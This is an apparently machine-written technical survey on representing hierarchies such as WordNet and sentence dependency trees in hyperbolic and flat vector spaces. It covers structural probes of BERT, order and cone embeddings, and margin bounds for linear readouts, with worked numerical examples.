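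In hyperbolic space, two leaves at radius r are further from each other than from the centre once r exceeds about −2·ln sin(θ/2), however small the angle θ between them. Giving each of 82,114 nouns its own direction in the plane therefore requires a radius of at least 20.3, which is too large for 32-bit coordinates on the disk to represent. In five dimensions the directions can be further apart, so a radius of about 6 is enough, well within the limit of 12.2 in Nickel and Kiela's training.

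The need for dozens of flat dimensions also depends on using one point per noun and comparing distances. *Hierarchical Retrieval* (You, Jayaram and colleagues, 2025) gives each noun two vectors, one as a query and one as a possible ancestor, and compares them by dot product. The paper proves that such vectors can separate a noun's ancestors from all other nouns with on the order of s·log m dimensions, where m is the number of nouns and s is the most ancestors any noun has, counting the noun itself. The proof gives each noun a random unit vector as a possible ancestor and builds its query vector by summing its ancestors' vectors. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so a query has a large dot product only with the vectors in its sum.

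After ordinary training, a 64-dimensional embedding of WordNet recovered 71.4% of the ancestors up to eight steps away, but only 19.4% of those exactly eight steps away. A second round of training that favoured distant pairs raised these figures to 92.3% and 75.7%. The space had not changed, so most of the initial errors came from the training.

### Hyperbolic distance from ordinary vectors

A network doesn't need curved layers to use hyperbolic distances. A stored vector is a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists depends on the formula that the next computation applies to them. For hyperbolic space there is a simple formula in a second set of coordinates, the hyperboloid model. A point at radius r has a coordinate x₀ = cosh r, and its other coordinates form a vector x of length sinh r that points in the direction of the point. As De Sa and colleagues write it, the distance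 between two points is

d = arcosh(x₀y₀ − x·y).

The expression in brackets is a bilinear form, meaning a sum of products that each take one coordinate from each vector, with fixed coefficients.

An attention head is a component of a language model that passes information between positions in the text. It multiplies the hidden state at each of two positions by a different learned matrix and takes the dot product of the results, so its score is a bilinear form in the two hidden states. The higher the score, the more information passes. If the hidden states contain hyperboloid coordinates, one matrix can copy these coordinates and the other can copy them with the sign of x₀ reversed. The score is then x·y − x₀y₀ = −cosh d, which is highest for the nearest point in hyperbolic space. This application to attention is this report's own derivation, not a result of De Sa and colleagues. It shows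 that a head could rank points by hyperbolic distance, but not that any trained head does.

Flat distances between the same vectors can rank pairs in the opposite order from hyperbolic distances. For example, if points A and B are at radius 2 in perpendicular directions, and C is at radius 4 in the same direction as A, then A is closer to C (distance 2) than to B (3.3) in hyperbolic space. But the flat distance between the stored vectors is 33.4 for A and C and 5.1 for A and B. Flat distances between hidden states therefore can't rule out that a later layer uses hyperbolic ones.

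A real attention head would face some obstacles. The coordinate x₀ = √(1 + |x|²) isn't a linear function of x, so an earlier layer would have to compute it. Models such as Gemma also rescale every hidden state to a standard length before attention, so the hidden state's other coordinates would have to compensate for the points' different lengths.

Precision is a further limit, since cosh r and sinh r become almost equal as r grows. According to *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* (Shin, 2026), they round to the same stored number from r = 2.8 in bfloat16, 8.4 in 32-bit and 18.7 in 64-bit arithmetic, about half the usable radius of the Poincaré ball. Points further out can still be useful, but only for comparing large distances. At r = 5 in bfloat16, rounding errors in x₀y₀ can be as large as cosh 3.8, so distances shorter than 3.8 are hard to tell apart. Programmers can avoid the problem by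 writing the distance as a sum of terms that are never negative, but an attention head can use only the dot product.

### How much of the case for curved space remains

The strongest theoretical argument for hyperbolic space concerns learning from examples, not just storing a known tree. In *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning*, Rawal and Vishwanath (2026) consider a tree with n leaves placed inside a ball of fixed size in k-dimensional flat space. Because the ball has limited room, two leaves from distant branches must lie very close together, at a distance of order n^(−1/(2k)) relative to the ball. A readout that separates the branches must change steeply between these leaves, and learning a steep function takes many examples. Since n grows exponentially with depth, so do the steepness and the number of examples. In hyperbolic space, a readout of constant steepness is enough.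 If the number of children per node is fixed, the number of examples then grows only in proportion to depth, and Rawal and Vishwanath prove that this is the best possible rate.

The exponential gap depends on keeping the dimension k fixed as the tree gets deeper. Ignoring constant factors, n^(1/(2k)) for 82,114 leaves is 3.1 in five dimensions, 1.12 in fifty and 1.003 in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. At a language model's width, the theorem places almost no constraint on a hierarchy of WordNet's size.

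Nickel and Kiela also hid some of the links between nouns and ancestors during training and tested whether the embedding could predict them. With 200 dimensions, the Poincaré ball scored 85.5% and flat space scored 49.0%. If hyperbolic space really does generalize better at that size, this is a reason to prefer it even where flat space can store the whole hierarchy. But Bansal and Benton did not repeat this test, because its code and list of hidden links were not public. The regularization that lowered the other flat scores may have lowered this one too.

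Hyperbolic space has helped less on other tasks. Dhingra and colleagues learned hyperbolic word vectors from text, which did better than flat ones on tests of whether one word implies another, but worse on tests of similarity. Their hyperbolic sentence vectors brought no consistent improvement. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) reports that a flat method reconstructs WordNet better than ten-dimensional hyperbolic embeddings. That method represents each concept by a linear subspace instead of a point, but it uses 64 or 128 dimensions.

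Some trained networks hardly use the curvature available to them. In *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, Kim, Kim and Jang (2026) examined seven released models that embed images and captions in hyperbolic space, with general concepts meant to lie near the centre and specific ones further out. The points lay so close to the centre, relative to the curvature, that the geometry stretched local distances by at most 2.2% compared with flat space. Alvarado describes a separate experiment in which flat models trained with the same hierarchy objective scored about as well as hyperbolic ones.

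Shin objects that arithmetic is part of the reason for the nearly flat results. Programmers limit the radius or choose a small curvature to prevent numerical failures, so a nearly flat result doesn't prove that curvature is useless. In Shin's own runs of one published training program, changing the numerical precision moved the radius of the image vectors, in the same relative units, from about 0.25 to 0.41. Both values are in the nearly flat region, and the ranges of retrieval scores overlapped. The runs support the objection that arithmetic affects the radius reached in training, but they don't show that a model with more curvature would perform better.

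## Sentence trees in BERT

Hyperbolic space can hold trees that flat space distorts, but flat space can also hold every tree exactly if its distances represent the square roots of tree distances. In 2019, two researchers found an approximate version of this arrangement in the language model BERT, where each tree describes the grammar of one sentence.

In a dependency tree, every word except the root depends on another word, its head. In "The cat often chases mice", the verb "chases" is the root. "Cat", "often" and "mice" depend on "chases", and "The" depends on "cat". Words next to each other in the sentence can be further apart in the tree. For example, "cat" and "often" are two edges apart.

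### An exact copy of the square roots

We give each edge its own axis and put the root at zero. Each word's vector is the sum of the unit steps for all edges on its path from the root. The example has four edges:

| Word | chases–cat | cat–The | chases–often | chases–mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| often | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| mice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

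The difference between "The" and "mice" is (1, 1, 0, −1). Its squared length is 3, the number of edges on the path The–cat–chases–mice.

The same holds for any two nodes of any tree. Their paths from the root may share some edges at the start, and these cancel when we subtract one vector from the other. This leaves one unit step for each edge on the path between the two nodes. The steps are all perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance equals the number of edges on that path.

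Straight-line distances between word vectors can't exactly match the tree distances in this sentence, because "chases" has three neighbours. To match the square roots of the tree distances, the three steps from "chases" only have to be perpendicular to one another, like the edges at the corner of a cube.

This arrangement copies the plain tree distances poorly. It places two nodes that are m edges apart at distance √m, so the distortion is the square root of the longest path's length. This is 1.73 for the example and up to 6.3 for a tree with 20 levels below its root, where the embedding described earlier stays below 2.4. But taking square roots doesn't change which of two distances is larger, so a computation that only compares distances gives the same result as with the tree distances. The coordinates also work as linear readouts, like the similar ones given earlier for the seven-node tree.

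Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, showed that no power lower than the square works for all trees. Two leaves of a star are 2 apart in the tree, so if the Euclidean distance raised to the power p is to equal the tree distance, they must be 2^(1/p) apart in Euclidean space. By the earlier bound for stars, the closest two of k leaves can be at most √(2k/(k−1)) apart. For p = 1.5, the required distance is 1.587, but with five leaves the closest two can be at most 1.581 apart. For any p below 2, a star with enough leaves has no exact embedding. Powers above 2 also work for every tree.

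### One dimension per edge, or far fewer

An exact copy of a tree with n nodes needs n − 1 dimensions, one for each edge. All exact copies have the same shape, so none fits in fewer dimensions. The tree of a 50-word sentence therefore needs only 49 dimensions, while WordNet's 82,114 nouns would need 82,113 if they formed a tree.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that an approximate embedding of the tree needs far fewer dimensions than an exact one. Coenen and colleagues describe a simple version that replaces the axes with random vectors. For each edge, we draw a vector with d independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1/d and add it to the parent's vector to get the child's. The edge vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between two nodes is approximately their distance in the tree.

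For two nodes m edges apart in d dimensions, the squared distance has mean m and standard deviation m·√(2/d). (This standard deviation follows from the distribution in Coenen and colleagues' proof, though they print a different one.) The typical error in squared distance is therefore 4.4% in 1,024 dimensions and 18% in 64, whatever the size of the tree. Placing a word requires only the vector of its head and a new random vector, not knowledge of the whole tree.

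### The structural probe

BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, is trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether BERT and an older recurrent model, ELMo, represent dependency trees in the distances between their hidden states.

A hidden state has to represent much besides grammar, so Hewitt and Manning looked for a linear map B that isolates the relevant part. They chose B to minimize

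Σ (1/n²) · Σ | d(i, j) − |B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² |,

where the first sum runs over sentences and the second over pairs of words, n is the length of the sentence, d(i, j) is the tree distance and hᵢ is the hidden state of word i. The same B has to work for all sentences. The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with hand-made grammatical analyses.

For each new sentence, Hewitt and Manning built a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total predicted distance. They counted how many edges of the true tree it contained and computed the rank correlation between true and predicted distances. Squaring the predicted distances changes neither score. As *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) points out, the order of the distances is enough to reconstruct the tree.

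| Vectors or baseline | True edges recovered | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| Weighted averages of these vectors | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| Untrained recurrent network on these vectors | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |
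| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 |

The fairest comparison for ELMo's first layer is the untrained recurrent network, which also mixes information between words but has random weights. A probe on this network's output recovers about 60% of the edges, mostly by linking nearby words. The 17-point gap between the two is therefore better evidence of learned syntax than the first layer's 77% score alone.

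A second probe, with its own linear map, predicted each word's depth below the root from the squared length of its mapped vector. On layer 16 of BERT-large, the word with the shortest mapped vector was the root in 90.1% of sentences.

Hewitt and Manning also limited the number of dimensions that B could map to. Accuracy stopped rising at 64 or 128 dimensions in all three models, though the hidden states have 768 or 1,024. The tree of a sentence with up to 65 words fits exactly into 64 dimensions, which is enough for almost any single sentence. But the probe misses about a fifth of the edges, and the theorem doesn't imply that one linear map will work for all sentences. The rough match between 64 and the length of long sentences may be a coincidence.

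### The square explained afterwards

Hewitt and Manning squared the flat distance because it gave better results. They suggested that the reason might have to do with the gradients during training, but left the question for future work. Coenen and colleagues answered it later in 2019 with the theorem above, which shows that squared distances, unlike plain ones, can match any tree exactly.

The theorem thus explained the finding after the fact. Researchers could have used it to predict the finding, since Coenen and colleagues cite an independent version from 2013 and related work by Isaac Schoenberg from 1937. The hypothesis that correctly predicted the result was empirical. Hewitt and Manning developed it on recurrent models such as ELMo and applied it unchanged to BERT, which has a different architecture.

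The explanation is also incomplete, because squared distances are easier to fit for a reason unrelated to trees. The probe's squared distance is linear in the entries of the matrix BᵀB, unlike the plain distance. Fitting squared distances could therefore give better results even if the hidden states matched plain distances equally well. Flat space also distorts plain distances only slightly for trees as shallow as those of most sentences, so the theorem alone doesn't imply a large difference in scores.

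Coenen and colleagues compared BERT's arrangement with the exact embedding, in which every edge has a squared length of 1. In layer 16 of BERT-large, after the probe's map, the average squared length ranged from about 1.2 for relations such as a verb and its particle to 2.5 for those such as the parts of a fixed expression. These deviations depend on the type of relation, unlike the random errors that random branches would cause.

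*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) mentions a possible explanation of the tree distances, in which the difference between two words' vectors encodes their grammatical relation. If this held exactly, all edges of one type would share a direction, but the theorem requires a separate direction for each edge. In "The cat chases the mouse", for example, the two articles are four edges apart. Each article depends on its noun through the same relation, so the two steps from noun to article would cancel, and the squared distance between the articles would be 2 instead of 4. The word vectors can therefore fit both the explanation and the theorem only approximately.

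### A hyperbolic probe

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, asked whether hyperbolic space would fit BERT's trees better than flat space. Their probe maps the hidden states linearly to 64 dimensions, moves the results into the Poincaré ball and applies the hyperbolic version of a second linear map. It is trained to make squared hyperbolic distances match tree distances. On layer 7 of BERT-base, it recovered 83.7% of tree edges, compared with 79.8% for Hewitt and Manning's flat probe. On layer 16 of BERT-large, it recovered 85.9%, compared with 81.7%. The gain was largest for long sentences.

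The hyperbolic probe's gain doesn't come from extra parameters. For BERT-base, it has about 53,000, while the flat probe, whose map wasn't limited to fewer dimensions, has about 590,000. The hyperbolic probe also did slightly worse than the flat one on ELMo's word vectors without context (25.8% against 26.8%), so it can't recover trees from just any input.

The tree theorems don't explain the gain either. Hyperbolic space represents plain tree distances better than flat space does, but Chen and colleagues fitted squared distances, which flat space can already represent exactly. The gain more likely comes from the shape of the probe's distance function. The flat probe uses only the difference between two hidden states, whereas in the hyperbolic probe the same sideways difference counts for more if the words lie further from the centre. This could correct errors that depend on a word's position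 in the tree.

An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that such a function can help even when the language model supplies no syntax. Chen and colleagues put a small recurrent network between the hidden states and the probe and trained both together. On ELMo's vectors without context, the flat version now recovered 68.4% of edges and the hyperbolic version 74.1%. Since these vectors carry no information about the rest of the sentence, the added network must have learned to parse. On ELMo's first layer, however, the two versions scored about the same. Chen and colleagues did not test their probe on the untrained recurrent network, the strongest of the 2019 baselines, which would have been a more direct check.

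The result shows that BERT's hidden states contain more information about trees than a flat linear probe recovers. It doesn't show that BERT arranges words in a hyperbolic space, and Chen and colleagues say they can't conclude this. Their tests with fewer dimensions suggest that the hidden states themselves limit how well the probes do. The hyperbolic probe did better than the flat one with few dimensions, but both stopped improving at about 64. Hyperbolic space has room for large trees in far fewer dimensions, so if lack of room had caused the plateau, the hyperbolic probe should have stopped improving earlier.

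### Adding direction

Distances alone don't show which of two linked words is the head. "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have the same distances between "cat", "chases" and "mouse".

Depth can give the direction of each edge, since a head is always one level above its dependents. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (2022) describes a method that combines the two 2019 probes. The method takes the shallowest word as the root and allows edges only from shallower words to deeper ones.

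In the exact embedding, one set of points gives both distance and depth, because the root is at zero and the squared length of a word's vector equals the word's depth. Chen and colleagues tested whether a single map can do this for BERT-base. When they trained a flat probe for both tasks at once, the share of recovered edges fell from 79.8% to 73.8% and the share of correct roots from 88.0% to 83.3%. One possible reason is that BERT may keep the relative positions of words without putting every sentence's root in the same place. Shifting all of a sentence's word vectors together changes their lengths but not the distances between them.

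*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) uses angles as well as distances. Its polar probe is also a linear map, trained so that the distance between two words shows whether they are linked and the direction of the difference between them shows the type of relation and which word is the head. For example, "cat" should have a different position relative to the verb as subject than as object.

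### Errors in newer models

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) fitted the distance probe and the polar probe to layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. Both probes recovered far more edges than the raw hidden states did, but they failed more often when the linked words were far apart in the sentence or deep in the tree. For words ten levels down, the probes did about as badly as the raw hidden states. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", putting three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe lost accuracy more slowly than the distance probe. The predictability of the words made little difference.

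In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored the probe separately on each grammatical relation in five models, from BERT-base to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. The probe recovered fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries best. It did badly on adverbial clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", although these are about as common as passive auxiliaries. The distance between the words in the sentence and the variety of meaning among the relation's heads together accounted for most of the variation between relations. The results did not carry over to a model trained on sentences with shuffled words.

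Flat geometry doesn't explain these errors. In the exact embedding, all edges have the same length, however far apart the words are in the sentence and however deep they are in the tree. With random branches, every edge has the same expected error. A limit of flat space would therefore not affect adverbial clauses more than other links. The models may represent these links less clearly, or in a form that a single linear map can't recover.

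A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the distances. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) found cases where a linear map recovered a concept's parent but editing the hidden state along the same directions had little effect on the model's predictions.

### The same probe on WordNet

The theorem applies to hierarchies of concepts as well as to sentence trees. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) fitted distance probes to WordNet, with randomly generated trees as a control for memorization. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues applied one method to both kinds of structure, in larger language models and in speech models, in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). They fitted squared distances in 200 dimensions, using a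 web corpus of 16,622 parsed sentences for syntax and 35,352 WordNet noun senses for meaning.

| Model | Sentence trees | WordNet nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 (speech), 94 million parameters | 0.76 | 0.1 |

The scores are rank correlations between true and predicted distances in each model's best layer. Scores for sentence trees soon stopped improving as text models grew. Scores for WordNet rose steadily with model size in Pythia and levelled off at the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

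The two columns aren't fully comparable, because word order alone gives a good score on sentences. Linking each word to the next gave a correlation of 0.58 on Hewitt and Manning's data, and Orhan and colleagues found that speech models trained on music or environmental sounds reached fairly high syntax scores for the same reason. WordNet has no equivalent of word order, although shared words in names such as "dog" and "hunting dog" help a little.

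A shortage of dimensions can't explain the low WordNet scores. If a tree's branches are random vectors in 200 dimensions, its squared distances have a typical error of 10%, whatever the tree's size. That error would still give a correlation far above 0.41. The theorem guarantees that a good arrangement exists for both kinds of tree, but it gives no reason to expect a network to learn one kind more closely than the other. That must depend on training, and next-word prediction may reward exact distances between distant concepts very little.

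Orhan and colleagues make a similar point about their own probe, noting that a model may need to separate "dog" from "cat" precisely but hardly needs an exact distance between "dog" and "river". They therefore also fitted a probe that ignores exact tree distances, using the contrastive objective that Nickel and Kiela had used for WordNet. This probe reconstructed the links of sentence trees better than the distance probe did, and it ranked related items better in both sentence trees and WordNet. The models' hidden states therefore seem to preserve which items are related more reliably than how far apart they are.

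## The "is a kind of" relation as a linear readout

Recording which concepts are kinds of others takes far fewer dimensions than preserving the distances between them. Two coordinates per node are enough for any tree, as the ranges of leaf numbers showed, and three are enough to give every concept a linear readout. But with so few dimensions, members and non-members of a category lie so close together that rounding errors mix them up. Readouts that tolerate noise may need a few thousand dimensions for a hierarchy the size of WordNet, which is about the width of a small language model.

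### Two lists describe a tree

The order dimension of a partial order is the smallest number of ranked lists that determine it. Each list contains all the items, and one item is above another in the partial order exactly when it comes earlier in every list.

A rooted tree needs at most two lists. To make the first, we walk through the tree from the root in depth-first order, finishing each branch before starting the next, and take children from left to right. For the second, we do the same but take children from right to left. An ancestor comes before its descendants in both lists. If neither of two nodes is an ancestor of the other, they lie on different branches below a common ancestor, so the two lists put them in opposite orders. The positions for the seven-node tree are as follows.

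| Node | Left-to-right list | Right-to-left list |
|---|---|---|
| organism | 1 | 1 |
| plant | 2 | 5 |
| flower | 3 | 7 |
| tree | 4 | 6 |
| animal | 5 | 2 |
| bird | 6 | 4 |
| fish | 7 | 3 |

"Plant" comes before "flower" in both lists, so a flower is a kind of plant. "Plant" comes before "bird" in one list but after it in the other, so neither is a kind of the other.

Hierarchies in which concepts have several parents can need many more lists. Suppose there are k general concepts and k specific ones, each set numbered 1 to k, and each specific concept falls under every general concept except the one with its own number. Some list must put specific 1 before general 1, because if every list put general 1 first, specific 1 would wrongly count as falling under it. The same holds for every pair with matching numbers, but no list can do this for two pairs. For pairs 1 and 2, it would have to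 put specific 1 before general 1, general 1 before specific 2, specific 2 before general 2, and general 2 before specific 1, so specific 1 would have to come before itself. Each of the k pairs therefore needs its own list.

*The Geometry of Meaning* (Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,213 nouns in WordNet have more than one parent. This is less than 3% of the total, so WordNet is close to a tree, but the count alone doesn't determine WordNet's order dimension.

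### Learning an order

Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015), in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, trained vectors to represent an order directly. Each concept gets a vector without negative coordinates, and x is a kind of y if every coordinate of x is at least as large as the same coordinate of y. The most general concept is at the origin. Training uses the penalty

E(x, y) = |max(0, y − x)|²,

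where the maximum applies to each coordinate separately. The penalty is zero exactly when x is a kind of y. Training lowers it for true pairs and pushes it above a fixed value for false ones.

Vendrov and colleagues gave each of 82,192 WordNet concepts a 50-dimensional vector and held back 4,000 of the 838,073 true pairs for testing. They made false pairs by replacing one concept in a true pair with a random one. The order embedding classified 90.6% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 84.2% for the same method with a symmetric similarity measure. But chaining the known pairs without any learning scored 88.2%, so most of the result follows from transitivity, which an order embedding satisfies automatically.

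In a small two-dimensional experiment, the trained vectors reproduced all the true pairs but added two false ones. If that part of WordNet is a tree, two coordinates can represent it without errors, so the training produced the false pairs.

Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings*, object that order embeddings have too little room. The region of points that count as kinds of a concept x overlaps heavily with the regions of other concepts, and in n dimensions at most n regions can each have an unlimited part to themselves. The lack of room matters for distances and robustness, but not for whether an exact order embedding exists. For example, with the list positions above as coordinates, the regions of "plant" and "animal" overlap wherever both coordinates are at least 5, but no node lies in that overlap.

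Ganea and colleagues use cones instead. Each concept's cone has its tip at the concept's point and opens away from the centre of the space. All points inside it count as kinds of that concept. For the relation to be transitive, any concept inside a cone must have its own cone inside as well, and this determines how wide the cones can be. Take a cone in flat space whose tip is at distance r from the centre and whose side makes an angle ψ with its axis. If we follow the side outwards to distance r′, the law of sines gives the angle ψ′ between the side and the direction away from the centre:

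r′ · sin ψ′ = r · sin ψ.

A cone with its tip at that point can't be wider than ψ′ without crossing the side of the larger cone. The widest cones that always nest therefore keep r·sin ψ constant. In hyperbolic space, sinh r replaces r, so the cones narrow exponentially with distance while the space available to them grows exponentially. Ganea and colleagues report that hyperbolic cones predict missing WordNet links better than order embeddings or Nickel and Kiela's distances do. Those distances are symmetric, so they can't show which of two concepts is more general.

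### WordNet in spacetime

Anabalón and colleagues represent the order with the spacetime of special relativity, in which one event can influence another only if light has time to travel between them. Each noun is an event with two coordinates of space and one of time. A noun must come later than each of its ancestors by at least the distance between them in space. The algorithm gives the nouns random positions and the same time, and then moves nouns later until no pair breaks the rule. To find a noun's parent, it takes all the events that could have influenced the noun and chooses the one with the smallest value of

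(difference in time)² − (distance in space)².

This procedure recovered the right chain of ancestors for about 90% of nouns in batches of 10,000, and a repair step corrected the others. After about eight hours on a desktop computer, the embedding reproduced the chains of all 82,115 nouns. To make this possible, Anabalón and colleagues had kept only one chain per noun, which turned WordNet into a tree.

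One dimension of space is enough for a tree. With one space coordinate x and time t, an earlier event can influence a later one exactly when both t + x and t − x are at least as large for the later event. We can therefore set these two quantities to a node's positions in the two lists. The parent test also works, because the value it minimizes is the product of the differences in list position. For "bird", this product is 1 · 2 = 2 with "animal" and 5 · 3 = 15 with "organism", so "animal" is the parent. This embeds any tree exactly in two-dimensional spacetime, using only whole numbers up to n.

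Anabalón and colleagues also suggest that three dimensions may be enough for any hierarchical dataset, at least locally. But no fixed number of dimensions is enough for every partial order. If we split n items into two equal halves and freely choose which items in the first half are above which items in the second, we get at least 2^(n²/4) partial orders. With a fixed number of coordinates per item, the number of orders that such distance and time comparisons can distinguish grows only as n^(cn) for some constant c, which is smaller for large n. Anabalón and colleagues' method for nouns with two parents also depends on very fine differences. In a test on 1,182 mammals, they accepted a second parent only if it was within 10⁻⁶ of the main one.

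### One threshold instead of two comparisons

An order embedding makes a separate comparison for each coordinate, whereas a linear readout has only one threshold. One more coordinate closes this gap for trees. Give every node its number v in the left-to-right list. A concept and everything below it then have consecutive numbers, from a to b. "Plant" covers 2 to 4, for example, and "animal" covers 5 to 7. The number v lies in this range exactly when (v − a)(b − v) ≥ 0. Multiplying out gives

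(v − a)(b − v) = (v², v, 1) · (−1, a + b, −ab).

The vector (v², v, 1) depends only on the node and the other vector only on the concept, so this is a linear readout in three dimensions. The values for three of the concepts are:

| Node | Vector | "plant" readout | "animal" readout | "bird" readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| organism | (1, 1, 1) | −3 | −24 | −25 |
| plant | (4, 2, 1) | 0 | −15 | −16 |
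| flower | (9, 3, 1) | 1 | −8 | −9 |
| tree | (16, 4, 1) | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| animal | (25, 5, 1) | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| bird | (36, 6, 1) | −8 | 1 | 0 |
| fish | (49, 7, 1) | −15 | 0 | −1 |

Members score 0 or more and other nodes score −1 or less, so a threshold of −½ separates them. Geometrically, the nodes lie on a parabola, and a straight line can cut off any stretch of it.

This trick is based on a general concept called sign rank. Given a table with a plus where a relation holds and a minus where it doesn't, the sign rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which dot products can have all the right signs. Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta show that replacing zero with one adjustable threshold for the whole table saves at most one dimension. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) restates a 1985 construction by Noga Alon, Peter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl. If the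 sign changes at most s times along any row, a polynomial of degree s can reproduce each row's signs, so s + 1 dimensions are enough. In a tree the sign changes at most twice, so three dimensions are enough. If some concepts have several parents, the members of a category may form several separate stretches, and m stretches need at most 2m + 1 dimensions.

Three dimensions are also the minimum for any tree with four or more leaves. This follows from a result cited in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026).

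### How small the margin becomes

The margin of these three-dimensional readouts is tiny. In the table above, the vector of "fish" has length 49.5, its readout has length 51, and the scores of "fish" and "bird" are half a unit from the threshold. Dividing that half unit by both lengths gives a margin of about 0.0002. For larger trees, the margin shrinks roughly as 1/(2n⁴), which gives about 10⁻²⁰ for 82,114 nodes.

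Placing the nodes evenly around a circle in depth-first order gives a larger margin. Every category is then an arc, which a straight line can separate from the other nodes. The margin is 0.10 for the seven-node tree and about 5/n² for large trees. With 82,114 nodes, that is 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, still far too small for 32-bit numbers, which have relative rounding errors of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A trained network couldn't rely on such readouts, even though they are mathematically correct.

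Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta also prove that computing the smallest possible dimension for an arbitrary relation is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. But if the number of dimensions is unrestricted, semidefinite programming, a standard optimization technique, efficiently finds the arrangement with the largest margin. They therefore suggest the margin as a better target for designing embeddings.

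### Readouts that tolerate noise

The earlier arrangement with one coordinate per node gives a large margin. Each node's vector is the sum of its own axis and the axes of all its ancestors, so each readout is exactly 1 for members and 0 for everything else.

If the tree has h levels below the root, no vector is longer than √(h+1). With the threshold at ½, the margin is therefore

1/(2√(h+1)).

The margin is 0.29 for the seven-node tree and 0.12 for a tree with 16 levels, however many nodes it has. The construction also works when concepts have several parents, but the margin then depends on the largest number of ancestors any concept has.

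Bangachev and colleagues show that this is close to the best possible margin in a harder problem, where every set of k items out of n must have its own readout. The best margin in that problem is about 1/(2√k), even with unlimited dimensions. Here k corresponds to h + 1, the number of concepts that apply to a node at the bottom of the tree. A tree involves far fewer combinations of concepts, so it may allow a larger margin.

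The construction uses n dimensions, but random projection can reduce this number while keeping most of the margin. The following estimate is a rough calculation, not a published result. We replace the axes with random unit vectors in d dimensions, as You and colleagues did in their proof about retrieving ancestors. Each readout is then 1 or 0 plus an error from up to h + 1 nearly perpendicular vectors, with a typical size of √((h+1)/d). The readout fails if the error exceeds ½ in the wrong direction, and the chance of this is at most about exp(−d/(8(h+1))). There are n² pairs of a node and a concept, so we can expect no failures if

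d ≥ 4 · (h+1) · 4 ln n.

For n = 82,114 and h = 16, this is 4 · 17 · 4 · 11.3, or about 3,100 dimensions. With 20 levels it is about 3,800. At these sizes, some readouts would come very close to their thresholds. Keeping all errors below ¼, which preserves about half the margin, takes four times as many dimensions.

With Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the same calculation would predict about 140 errors among 6.7 billion pairs if every noun had 16 ancestors. WordNet's nouns have only nine on average, so the expected number is much lower. Gemma therefore has enough dimensions for nearly error-free readouts of the whole noun hierarchy, at least if nothing else uses them. Measurements would be needed to determine whether Gemma has learned such membership vectors.

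A network could also adjust its readouts to the errors instead of using the random vectors themselves. The earlier bound of order log n/m² dimensions for a margin of m applies here too, and Bangachev and colleagues prove that this many dimensions are enough to keep nearly the whole margin. For the tree, the bound is again of order (h+1)·log n. The proof compresses only one of the two sets of vectors and then finds the other. A readout with margin m exists exactly when every weighted average of the vectors, after reversing those that should score negative, has length at least m. The compression therefore only has to preserve the lengths of these averages. An average of a few vectors can approximate each of these averages, so the number of lengths to preserve is manageable.

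General bounds can greatly underestimate how well a hierarchy fits. Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta show that unit vectors can achieve a gap of at least 1/√(DE) between related and unrelated pairs, where D and E are the largest numbers of links out of and into a node. In a hierarchy, one of these is the largest number of concepts that apply to any node, and the other is the number of nodes below the root. For a tree with 82,114 nodes and 16 levels, the guaranteed gap is 0.0008. Representing each node as a sum of axes gives a gap of 1/√17, or 0.24.

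### When the value itself matters

A threshold only tests whether a score is above or below it. If a later layer instead uses the score directly, for example by adding up several scores, the values must meet the much stricter requirement of being close to 1 or 0.

Suppose n separate leaf concepts each have a readout that gives exactly 1 for the concept itself and 0 for the others. The table of these values is the n × n identity matrix, which has rank n. Dot products in d dimensions can only produce matrices of rank d or less, so the readouts need at least n dimensions. The same bound holds for all the nodes of a tree with n nodes in total. If we list ancestors before descendants, the table is triangular with ones on the diagonal, so it also has rank n.

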